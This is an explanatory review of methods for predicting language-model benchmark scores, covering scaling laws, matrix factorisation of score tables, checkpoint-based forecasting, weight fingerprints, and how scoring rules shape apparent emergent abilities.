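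The choice of data had a larger effect. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on one trillion tokens. Models trained on Nemotron-CC, a dataset of filtered and partly rewritten web text, scored 3 points higher on average than those trained on one rival dataset and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The 8-billion-parameter Canon model, also trained on Nemotron-CC, matched Llama 3.1 8B with a fifteenth as many training tokens. A predictor using only parameter count and number of training tokens would have given it a much lower score.

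Careful tuning can matter as much as a new architecture. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's transformer trained on the same data with the same budget. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their features may miss such optimisation details. A family intercept would include the effect of tuning if the developer tuned the small and large models equally well.

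A family's intercept may be unreliable if it is based on the score of a very small model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random training settings at each model size. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A very small model is therefore more likely to be poorly tuned, and if it is, an intercept based on its score would make the whole family look too weak.

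Lourie and colleagues also assume, based on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever their losses match. Allen-Zhu's other 48 runs suggest that this depends on which capabilities a benchmark tests. These runs used linear models, which, like Mamba, compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. They matched or beat transformers on the 13-benchmark average, but were worse at finding a person's birth year in 500 tokens of text. Knowing the training data can improve a prediction more than knowing the type of architecture for common tests of knowledge and common sense, but predictions for tests that require finding details in a long prompt need to account for the architecture too.

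### When the documentation is missing

Some published models have little or no documentation, and others have misleading names. If the weights are available, they can show which model a developer started from. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) computes a kind of fingerprint from the weights without running the model.

The method starts with the weight matrices, the tables of parameters in each layer. For a matrix W, it computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. It then summarises the larger half of the eigenvalues in one number:

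α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

The sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues λᵢ, and λ₀ is the next largest. A low α means that the largest eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Doubling every weight leaves α unchanged because α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

A standard transformer has seven types of weight matrix in each layer. For each type, the method lists α from the first layer to the last and calculates the rank correlation between two models' lists. The similarity of the two models is the average of the seven correlations. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to alter this pattern. Six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original.

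Zhang and colleagues used the method to match 128 fine-tuned or otherwise modified models to eight possible base models, and 126 of the matches were correct. Most of the confusion was between two versions of Mistral 7B. However, a high similarity doesn't prove that one model descends from another. The first Llama 7B had a similarity of 0.92 with Llama 2 7B, although Zhang and colleagues class them as unrelated. Choosing the closest of several candidates is therefore safer than treating every similarity above some threshold as a match.

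The researchers also used the fingerprints to predict scores. They repeatedly split 499 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard at random into two halves. They predicted each model's score in one half from the scores of the three most similar models in the other, giving closer matches more weight. The mean absolute error was 2.0 points on MMLU, 2.3 on ARC, 3.0 on TruthfulQA and 3.3 on HellaSwag. EmbedLLM, a method that runs each model on a set of prompts and records its internal activity, was more accurate on ARC and TruthfulQA but less accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag. It also took about eight times as long to process a 7-billion-parameter model.

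These errors look smaller than those of Liu and colleagues, but splitting a leaderboard randomly in half leaves many closely related models on both sides. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the method with copying the score of the documented base model, so it's unclear what the fingerprint adds when a model's ancestry is known. The fingerprint does seem to detect some differences between relatives, because its predictions ranked fine-tuned models that had gained more than five points over their base significantly better than chance in seven of eight tests.

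For an undocumented model, the fingerprint can suggest a likely base model, whose training data and scores the predictor can then use. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, which they describe as derived from Qwen2.5-14B. Its similarity to that model was 0.91, compared with 0.30 for the older Qwen1.5-14B. Huawei has denied basing Pangu Pro MoE on another company's model, so this case can't confirm that the method works.

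The method doesn't work for a model that nobody has trained yet or whose developer keeps the weights private. If the reference set contains no related models, the method still averages the scores of the three closest ones, without any warning.

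## What gives a better prediction than size and family?

Predicting a score from size and family requires no measurements of the model itself. Once developers have trained the model, even partly, they have better evidence, such as its scores on other benchmarks or its accuracy earlier in training. If the benchmark hasn't been built yet, a language model can still estimate its difficulty from a description.

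### A few scores from the same model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict the missing entries in a table of published scores. Their table, from May 2026, covers 84 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, and 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of its cells are filled. The scores come from developers' announcements and public leaderboards, and testing methods differ between sources. A change of testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark so that the predictor couldn't copy a hidden score from a near-duplicate.

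Their method, BenchPress, is a form of the matrix factorisation that Ye and colleagues tried on BIG-bench. It first converts each percentage score s to the logit scale, ln(s / (100 − s)), on which 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 95% becomes 2.94. It then rescales each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. It corrects a simple estimate based on averages using two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, which makes it a "rank-2" method. Finally, it converts the result back to a percentage.

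A simplified example leaves out the rescaling and the model's own average. Suppose results from other models have already fixed the numbers for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average score | Average on the logit scale | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 50% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Science | 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.5 |

A new model scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on coding, or 1.39 and 0.41 on the logit scale. Its two numbers therefore add up to 1.39 and differ by 0.41, which makes them 0.90 and 0.49. Its predicted science score is 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 1.99, or 88%. With only the first number, the prediction would be 85%. The second number raises it because the model is better at mathematics than at coding, and the science test is more like the mathematics test than the coding test.

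Like the S-curve, the logit scale keeps predictions below 100%.

In the real table, the benchmarks' numbers are unknown too. BenchPress holds them fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the fit stops changing. A penalty on large numbers keeps a model with few scores from getting an extreme profile.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores. They also found that two components explain more than 90% of the variation in blocks of the table that have no missing scores, but this is weaker evidence because the blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks (13) has only six models, which can differ in at most five independent ways once the averages are removed. The first component follows general capability. The second separates long-context and coding tests from web-search tests and competition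 mathematics.

### How accurate is BenchPress?

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid about half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. Models have 31 published scores on average, so the predictor typically had about 15 other scores from the same model. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

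BenchPress needs at least one of a new model's scores to predict the others. If a model has no scores, the natural substitute is to predict each benchmark's average over the other models. In the main test, this had a median error of about 10 points, which BenchPress cut roughly in half when given half of a model's scores.

A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, the predictor learned only from earlier models and a few randomly chosen scores from the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. A single score seems to help little, since 9.2 is close to the error from using benchmark averages, although the two tests cover different models.

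The figures for five and ten revealed scores are too favourable, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. The typical model in this test has 34 scores. If ten of them count as errors of zero, only about 30% of the real prediction errors fall below the median over all 34. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so with ten revealed its median is the smallest of the other eleven errors, about 0.5 points. The distortion is much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores. Its median error was 7.0 points with five revealed scores and 5.7 with ten.

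Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the most informative benchmarks to run. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The median error was 3.9 points with these five and 4.5 with a cheaper set of five. These figures also count known scores as perfect predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks and measured the error on the same table, so the result may not hold for new models. They recommend repeating the search whenever the table changes.

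BenchPress also ordered 84% of pairs of models correctly on the same benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

### Would size or developer improve it?

BenchPress does not use parameter count or developer as an input, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked whether either affects its errors. Among the 25 models with published sizes, larger models were not clearly easier or harder to predict. Hiding all the other models from the same developer did not clearly raise the error either, although one of the two error measures came close to their significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.011).

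These checks don't show whether size or family would improve the predictions. The developer test kept half of the model's own scores, which probably already reflect most of what the family name would add. Size and family should help most when a model has one score or none. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest adding size, architecture and training data in such cases but have not tested this.

### When can the estimate be trusted?

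BenchPress comes with a second predictor that estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. It uses how much the predictions of a dozen or so alternative methods differ, and how many scores are known for that model and that benchmark. It also uses how closely the most similar model and benchmark have matched them. The fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated errors had a median error of 1.8 points.

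The same estimates can produce a range for each score. A range meant to contain the true score 90% of the time was about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either side of the prediction. That is much less precise than a median error of 4.6 suggests, because the median doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are. Someone deciding whether a model will reach a required score needs the range as well.

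### The first part of a training run

A developer who has started training a model can test it at intermediate checkpoints. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected results for 485 pretrained models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Their predictions were substantially more accurate when they included intermediate checkpoints than when they used final results alone.

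They also studied how to predict from only a few models. Models close in size to the target were generally the most informative, but results vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so several small models can be more useful than one larger one. For a new family, a single trained model was often enough if the other coefficients came from existing families, which is much like using a family intercept with a shared slope. Their scaling laws predict loss, so their errors can't be compared with errors in benchmark scores.

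*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses checkpoints to predict benchmark accuracy directly. Its predictor, NeuNeu, is a small neural network that takes as input the language model's accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of training between checkpoints, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The researchers fitted it to 144 published training runs, covering 24 training datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. In tests, NeuNeu saw the first 20% of a new run and predicted accuracy at every later checkpoint.

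Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves that convert loss to accuracy. NeuNeu had the accuracies from the first fifth of the run. The logistic curves had none of the run's accuracies, but they did have the true loss at every later checkpoint, which nobody would know in advance. A version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the early accuracies and a more flexible predictor.

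The 2.0-point error is an average over every checkpoint after the first fifth of training. Some of those checkpoints come soon after the last known result, when accuracy has had little time to change, so the error at the end of a run may be larger. The comparison also lacks the obvious baseline of assuming that accuracy stays at its last known value.

To test unfamiliar families, the researchers used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. NeuNeu had the lowest error of all the methods on these models. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as they were on new runs of familiar models. This suggests that a relationship between loss and accuracy learned from one group of families can fail badly on another, and that a model's own early scores help correct for this.

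NeuNeu also worked on 13 tasks left out of its fitting data, again with access to the model's early accuracies on those tasks. Its ranges were meant to contain 80% of true accuracies and contained 77.6%. All the tasks involve choosing between fixed answers, so these results may not carry over to tests where the model has to write a solution.

### Reading a correct solution

Early checkpoints are less useful on hard benchmarks, where a partly trained model may score close to zero for a long time. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for signs of progress that the score doesn't show. They give the model a question and measure how well it predicts each token of a worked solution, usually written by a stronger model.

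For example, suppose the next token in the solution is "7", and the model gives "5" the highest probability and "7" the second highest. The model would have written the wrong number, but the correct one was among its top five choices. If the correct token is in the top five more often as training continues, the model is improving even if its final answers are still wrong. Patel and colleagues calculate ten such statistics and average each one in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight. This produces 80 *proxy metrics*, all calculated by running the model once over the solution, without generating any text.

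In one test, Patel and colleagues forecast the final accuracy of OLMo-3-7B on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points using proxy metrics, 5.9 using loss on web text and 5.5 using training compute. They report the errors as RMSE, but each benchmark has only one final checkpoint, so its RMSE is the absolute error of one prediction.

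The results vary a lot around the average. The proxy gave the best prediction on five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. All ten results also come from a single training run.

Compute has the advantage that a developer knows the planned amount before training starts, while a proxy metric's final value has to be extrapolated or measured after training. In a separate test on six reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated proxy metrics to about four times the training compute, with an average error of 3% of the metric's range over the run. It therefore seems possible to forecast the metric first and then use it to predict the score.

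Another test ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks. A ranking method used results on four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine the 80 metrics, and was then tested on the other two. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The test didn't include a ranking by parameter count, so it doesn't show how much the method improves on knowing only the models' sizes. The method also predicts only the models' order, not their scores, so its error can't be measured in points.

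The method can save even more compute when the choice is between training datasets. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to rank 25 datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would score. They ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute.

All of these uses require worked solutions and access to the model's token probabilities, so the method is most practical for open-weight models and for developers testing their own models.

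### A written description of the test

Park and colleagues tested language-model forecasts that used the least evidence of all, only a description of the benchmark with its name and results removed. Their dataset, EvalCast, contains 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 research papers. For each result, GPT-5-mini wrote a description based on the paper reporting the score and the paper introducing the benchmark. The description covers the task, how the questions were collected, how answers are marked and how the model was prompted.

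To check further that the forecasting model wasn't recalling published scores, the researchers compared its error on results from 2023–2024 with its error on results from 2025 papers, which came out after GPT-5's training data ended. GPT-5's mean absolute error was almost identical, at 14.7 and 14.8 points. They also checked 60 descriptions by hand. None revealed the score, and only one revealed the test's identity.

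Web search created a bigger problem because about 70% of the source papers became identifiable when GPT-5 could use its built-in search. The researchers replaced the built-in search with a tool that excluded those papers, and the error was then 14.0 points.

They also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. On the 23 forecasts where GPT-5 gave a confidence above 50%, the error was 9.3 points. Together, these checks make it unlikely that GPT-5 was mostly recalling published results.

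GPT-5 did respond to details of the test's design. When the researchers increased only the number of answer options, from 2 to 20, its forecasts fell in all 50 examples, by an average of 15.6 points. They didn't run the altered tests, so it's unclear whether the real scores would fall by as much. Among the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, the most common mistakes were predicting scores too close to chance and underestimating how errors add up over several steps of reasoning.

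The forecasts may be less accurate in practice than in this study. The descriptions come from finished papers, which usually contain more detail than an early plan for a benchmark. GPT-5's training data also probably included a lot about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would include nothing about those of a model that nobody has trained yet.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos later tested GPT-5.5 as a forecaster, but gave it numbers instead of descriptions. For each missing score, they gave it the model's known scores and the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. BenchPress had an error of 4.6 on the same scores, so a leading language model without the names did about as well as a simple factorisation. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned what the benchmarks measure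 or because it had memorised published scores, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Are the errors comparable?

The reported errors aren't directly comparable. BenchPress reports a median error, which is less affected by large misses than the mean errors in the other studies. The studies also cover different models and tests, and some sets of scores vary much more than others. Comparing each error with the error from guessing an average in the same study partly corrects for these differences.

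| Method | Evidence used | Error from guessing an average | Method's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 forecasts (Park and colleagues) | Description of the test and name of the model | 23.0 | 14.8 | 36% |
| BenchPress (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | About half of the model's published scores | 10.0 | 4.6 | 54% |
| NeuNeu (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*) | First fifth of the training run | 5.5 | 1.8 | 67% |

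*Errors in points. BenchPress's are medians and the others are means. NeuNeu's cover ten common benchmarks, not all 66 tasks.*

NeuNeu's error is less than half of BenchPress's, but much of that gap exists because the scores in NeuNeu's tests varied less. The reductions in error relative to a baseline aren't fully comparable either. Park and colleagues' baseline uses the same average for every test, while the other two use a separate average for each benchmark, which is harder to beat.

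By the same measure, size and the amount of training text alone can look just as good. Liu and colleagues' decision trees, using only these two inputs, cut the error in predicting MMLU scores by 67%. But that was one of their best results, and it probably benefited from related models in the fitting data.

None of these studies compares a size-and-family predictor with one that uses a few of the model's own scores, on the same models and benchmarks, so we don't know how much less accurate size and family alone are. The 25 models with published sizes in BenchPress's table would be enough for a small comparison. If the model already exists, running a tenth of the target benchmark's questions may be better, given that method's 1.5-point error on unfamiliar families.

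## What happens to the prediction when the scoring rule changes?

The shape of the curve that a predictor has to fit depends on the scoring rule, which every predictor described so far assumes is fixed. The same answers from the same models can give a smooth curve under one rule and a sudden jump under another.

### One set of answers, two curves

Suppose every answer on a test is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only when all ten tokens are right, so the expected score is p¹⁰. A more lenient rule could count the wrong tokens in each answer, which average 10 × (1 − p).

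| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy on each part of an answer from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three mistakes per answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 removes half a mistake and adds 25 points. If a developer's small models were all at 0.50 or below, they would probably all score zero on a 200-question test, and those scores would give no sign of the later rise.

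The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss). As the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.05, the score on one-token answers rises from 0.80 to 0.95, while the score on ten-token answers rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The score on longer answers starts rising later and then rises more steeply.

Token errors are not independent in practice, since one wrong digit early in a calculation often makes the later digits wrong too. Mistakes therefore cluster in the same answers, which leaves more answers entirely correct, so the real exact-match score would be somewhat higher than p¹⁰.

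### Does the scoring rule create emergent abilities?

According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, nobody could predict the jumps on emergent tasks by extrapolating from small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used a calculation like the one above to argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule, and that the models improve steadily but strict marking makes the improvement look sudden. A test with few questions adds to the effect, because a small model that rarely answers correctly will usually score zero on it.

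"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores jumped as models grew when the answer had four or five digits. The same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to reach the correct answer. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match.

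Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, in published BIG-bench results, only four of 39 scoring rules produced jumps that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. Exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for more than 92% of the cases, though that figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two rules. In a more direct test, they rescored Google's LaMDA models on tasks where multiple-choice scores had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

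*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. The exact-match score rises faster over the second interval than the first (64 points per tenfold increase in size, up from 21), but accuracy per digit rises more slowly (44 points, down from 64).

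The main reply is that users care about the score that changes abruptly. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make a similar objection to edit distance. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong but the sum is off by 7,000.

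Wei, the lead author of the original emergence paper, agreed that a smooth measure would be very useful if it could predict the abrupt score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. On some tasks, such as writing words in the phonetic alphabet, even the loss bends sharply.

Scoring rules can create jumps in benchmark scores, but later work shows that they don't explain all of them. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Du and others on three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Jumps on MMLU and a Chinese exam remained both when the models were scored with the Brier score and when they were scored by the probability they gave the correct option.

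An updated version of the survey also covers a 2026 study by Zhao and others, who trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on synthetic tasks, each from a different random starting point. Near the size where an ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a curve drawn from one run per size could show a jump. In a separate experiment with language data, the runs still split into two groups when measured with a continuous score.

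Sun and Wang, also cited in the survey, analysed thousands of leaderboard models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because pooling many families would blur a jump that happens at a different size in each.

### Why is multiple-choice accuracy hard to predict?

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, at 0.2 per wrong option, but incorrectly if one wrong option has all 0.6. Someone who forecast the 0.4 perfectly would therefore still not know whether the model would get the question right.

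In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the effect of changing the scoring rule, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's result, first using the log probability of the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, this correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, the share fell to about 40%. Converting the results to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

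Larger models tended to give more probability to both the correct and the wrong options. For any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These variations don't simply average out over many questions, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another matters only if it changes which option has the highest probability.

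The Brier score didn't solve this problem, since it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. It correlated with compute about as poorly as the rescaled probabilities did. Switching to the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 study, so a score can change smoothly without being easy to predict. These correlations are for single questions, though, and the average over a whole benchmark can still be fairly predictable.

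### Predicting the score in two steps

Two-step prediction is meant to forecast the abrupt measure, accuracy, from a smoother one, the loss on the correct answers. The first step predicts that loss from model size and training text, or from compute. The second converts it into accuracy.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this method, fitting both steps separately for each benchmark. The first step applies the Hoffmann formula to the benchmark's correct answers instead of general text. The resulting task loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, which reduces the effect of different tokenizers. The second step is an S-curve in which accuracy rises as the task loss falls:

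accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(task loss − L₀)))

The researchers trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used these to predict the scores of two much larger models trained on the same data mixture, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger ones.

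For both targets, the predictions were within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag and two common-sense tests, PIQA and Social IQa. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The predictions were worst on ARC-Challenge, where they were off by about 17% of the actual score. When the researchers predicted accuracy from N and D in one step, the average error was more than 30 points.

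This is good evidence that two-step prediction can work, but the eight benchmarks leave out BoolQ and Winogrande, which Bhagia and colleagues excluded as too noisy. The scoring rule also matters. The software compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, without showing the model lettered options. Bhagia and colleagues chose this format because models can't use lettered options reliably until they have several billion parameters, but they acknowledge that the lettered format better reflects what larger models can do. An accurate forecast of a model's MMLU score in one format shouldn't be treated as a forecast of its score in the other.

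*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports an even smaller error for an average over many tasks. Its method predicts the loss on each of 17 tasks, converts the losses to accuracies and combines them into an overall score called CORE. For one held-out model, the prediction was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. An overall score is easier to predict than a single benchmark because errors on individual tasks can cancel.

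### Predicting the score directly

An error in the predicted loss carries over to the predicted accuracy, and the second step can make it larger. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit the score directly:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Each benchmark has its own fitted values of A and α. If α is 0.3, ten times more compute halves −log Q, which replaces Q with its square root. A score of 0.30 would rise to 0.55, and another tenfold increase in compute would raise it to 0.74.

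The ten-token example suggests why this formula might work. In that example, the negative log of the exact-match score equals the number of tokens times the loss per token. If the loss on correct answers falls towards zero as a power law in compute, the formula follows. Krajewski and colleagues present the formula only as a good fit to their data, without deriving it from a mechanism.

They fitted it to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The largest had 17 billion parameters. The mean absolute error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, with individual benchmarks ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A second version replaces the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β to allow for different ratios of tokens to parameters. Its error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the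 largest runs and those with the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct formula with two-step methods on their own models. Their results seem to contradict those of Bhagia and colleagues:

| | Bhagia and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target's compute compared with the largest fitted model | About 80 and 200 times | Up to 6.7 times |
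| Two-step error | 3.8 and 4.2 points | 4.4 and 4.7 points |
| One-step error | More than 30 points | 1.5 points |

*The pairs of two-step errors are for two targets in the first study and two conversion formulas in the second.*

The extrapolation distances in the first row explain much of the apparent conflict. The direct formula did well over a short extrapolation, but Krajewski and colleagues did not test it over anything close to a hundredfold increase in compute. They also fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy to help. They warn that forecasts become unreliable when too few models reach that level.

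The direct formula seems better when the small models score clearly above chance and the target model is not much larger than they are. Two-step prediction has an advantage when scores are still close to chance but the loss on correct answers is already falling.

### When every small model scores near zero

Another approach is to make the test easier until small models can score on it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models varying amounts of help with each problem. They can show the first part of a worked solution, show the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token. They then fit one S-curve to all the results:

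score ≈ S(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

H is the amount of help. The full formula also has a fitted floor and ceiling. Since more help raises scores much as more compute does, results with hints show how steeply the curve rises. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with up to 10²³ FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast based only on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, with help from a stronger model, came within 3 percentage points of that score. An S-curve fitted to the same small models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. The first method needed repeated training runs. With only one run at each size, its average error over different sets of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

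The two kinds of written hint also worked on released model families. From only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary curve predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition. The actual score was 12%, and the forecast with hints missed it by 3 points. Across all families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main results cover cases where some models in a family score zero and others don't, which is where hints should help most. The written hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem.

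### More than one attempt

A benchmark can also give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts.

The average single-attempt score isn't enough to predict pass@k for a whole benchmark. Suppose a model scores 0.10 with one attempt. If it has a 10% chance on every question, its score with ten attempts is 0.65. If it always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, its score stays at 0.10. The prediction also requires either a measure of how the model's chances vary between questions or an estimate, from other data, of how extra attempts change the score.

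Earlier studies found that −log pass@k falls roughly as a power law in k, a pattern that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses as its starting point. Krajewski and colleagues combined this with training compute:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k

The formula's last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute. The formula was fitted to HumanEval results for models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, using up to 32 attempts. Its mean absolute error was 2.8 points on larger models and higher numbers of attempts.

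*Sloth* takes the other approach and predicts each question separately. Maia Polo and colleagues used published results of repeated attempts at MATH problems by ten models from the Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia families. They held out the largest model in each family when fitting *Sloth*. For each problem, they used the other seven models to fit a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of success from a model's latent skills. This borrows from item response theory, a method for analysing exam questions.

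Maia Polo and colleagues then estimated the skills of the three held-out models from size, training text and family, and used the regressions to predict each model's chance p of solving each problem. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems gave the predicted pass@k. They plot the predicted curves against the actual ones and describe the predictions as accurate. The method can make this forecast before anyone trains the larger model. However, seven models are very few for fitting a separate regression to every problem, and three held-out models are a small test.

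### The same questions, tested differently

Even with the same questions and number of attempts, scores depend on how the evaluator runs the test. Worked examples in the prompt can make a large difference. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Lu and others in which four older model families, tested without worked examples, did only slightly better than guessing on all but two of 22 tasks. In the BIG-bench results, scores often jumped when the prompt went from no examples to one.

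A change of prompt can also alter how steeply scores rise with model size. Wei notes that asking models to write out their reasoning, rather than answer directly, lowers the scores of small models but greatly raises those of large ones. Adding the same number of points to every forecast would not correct a predictor trained only on direct-answer scores.

Answer extraction can distort the slope in a similar way. Suppose a small model solves 30% of a set of problems and a large one solves 60%. The small model often doesn't follow the requested format, so the extraction software misses 40% of its correct answers but only 5% of the large model's. The recorded scores are 18% and 57%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 39. A predictor fitted to these scores would count better formatting as better problem-solving, and would probably predict too high a score for an even larger model.

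Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute a shift of more than 5 points to a change of testing software. That shift is larger than the average errors of both the direct formula and the two-step method, and about as large as many of *Sloth*'s errors, which ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 points in the earlier comparison of five families. On the invented four-option curve, changing training compute by a factor of about 1.7 moves a score of 0.63 by 5 points.

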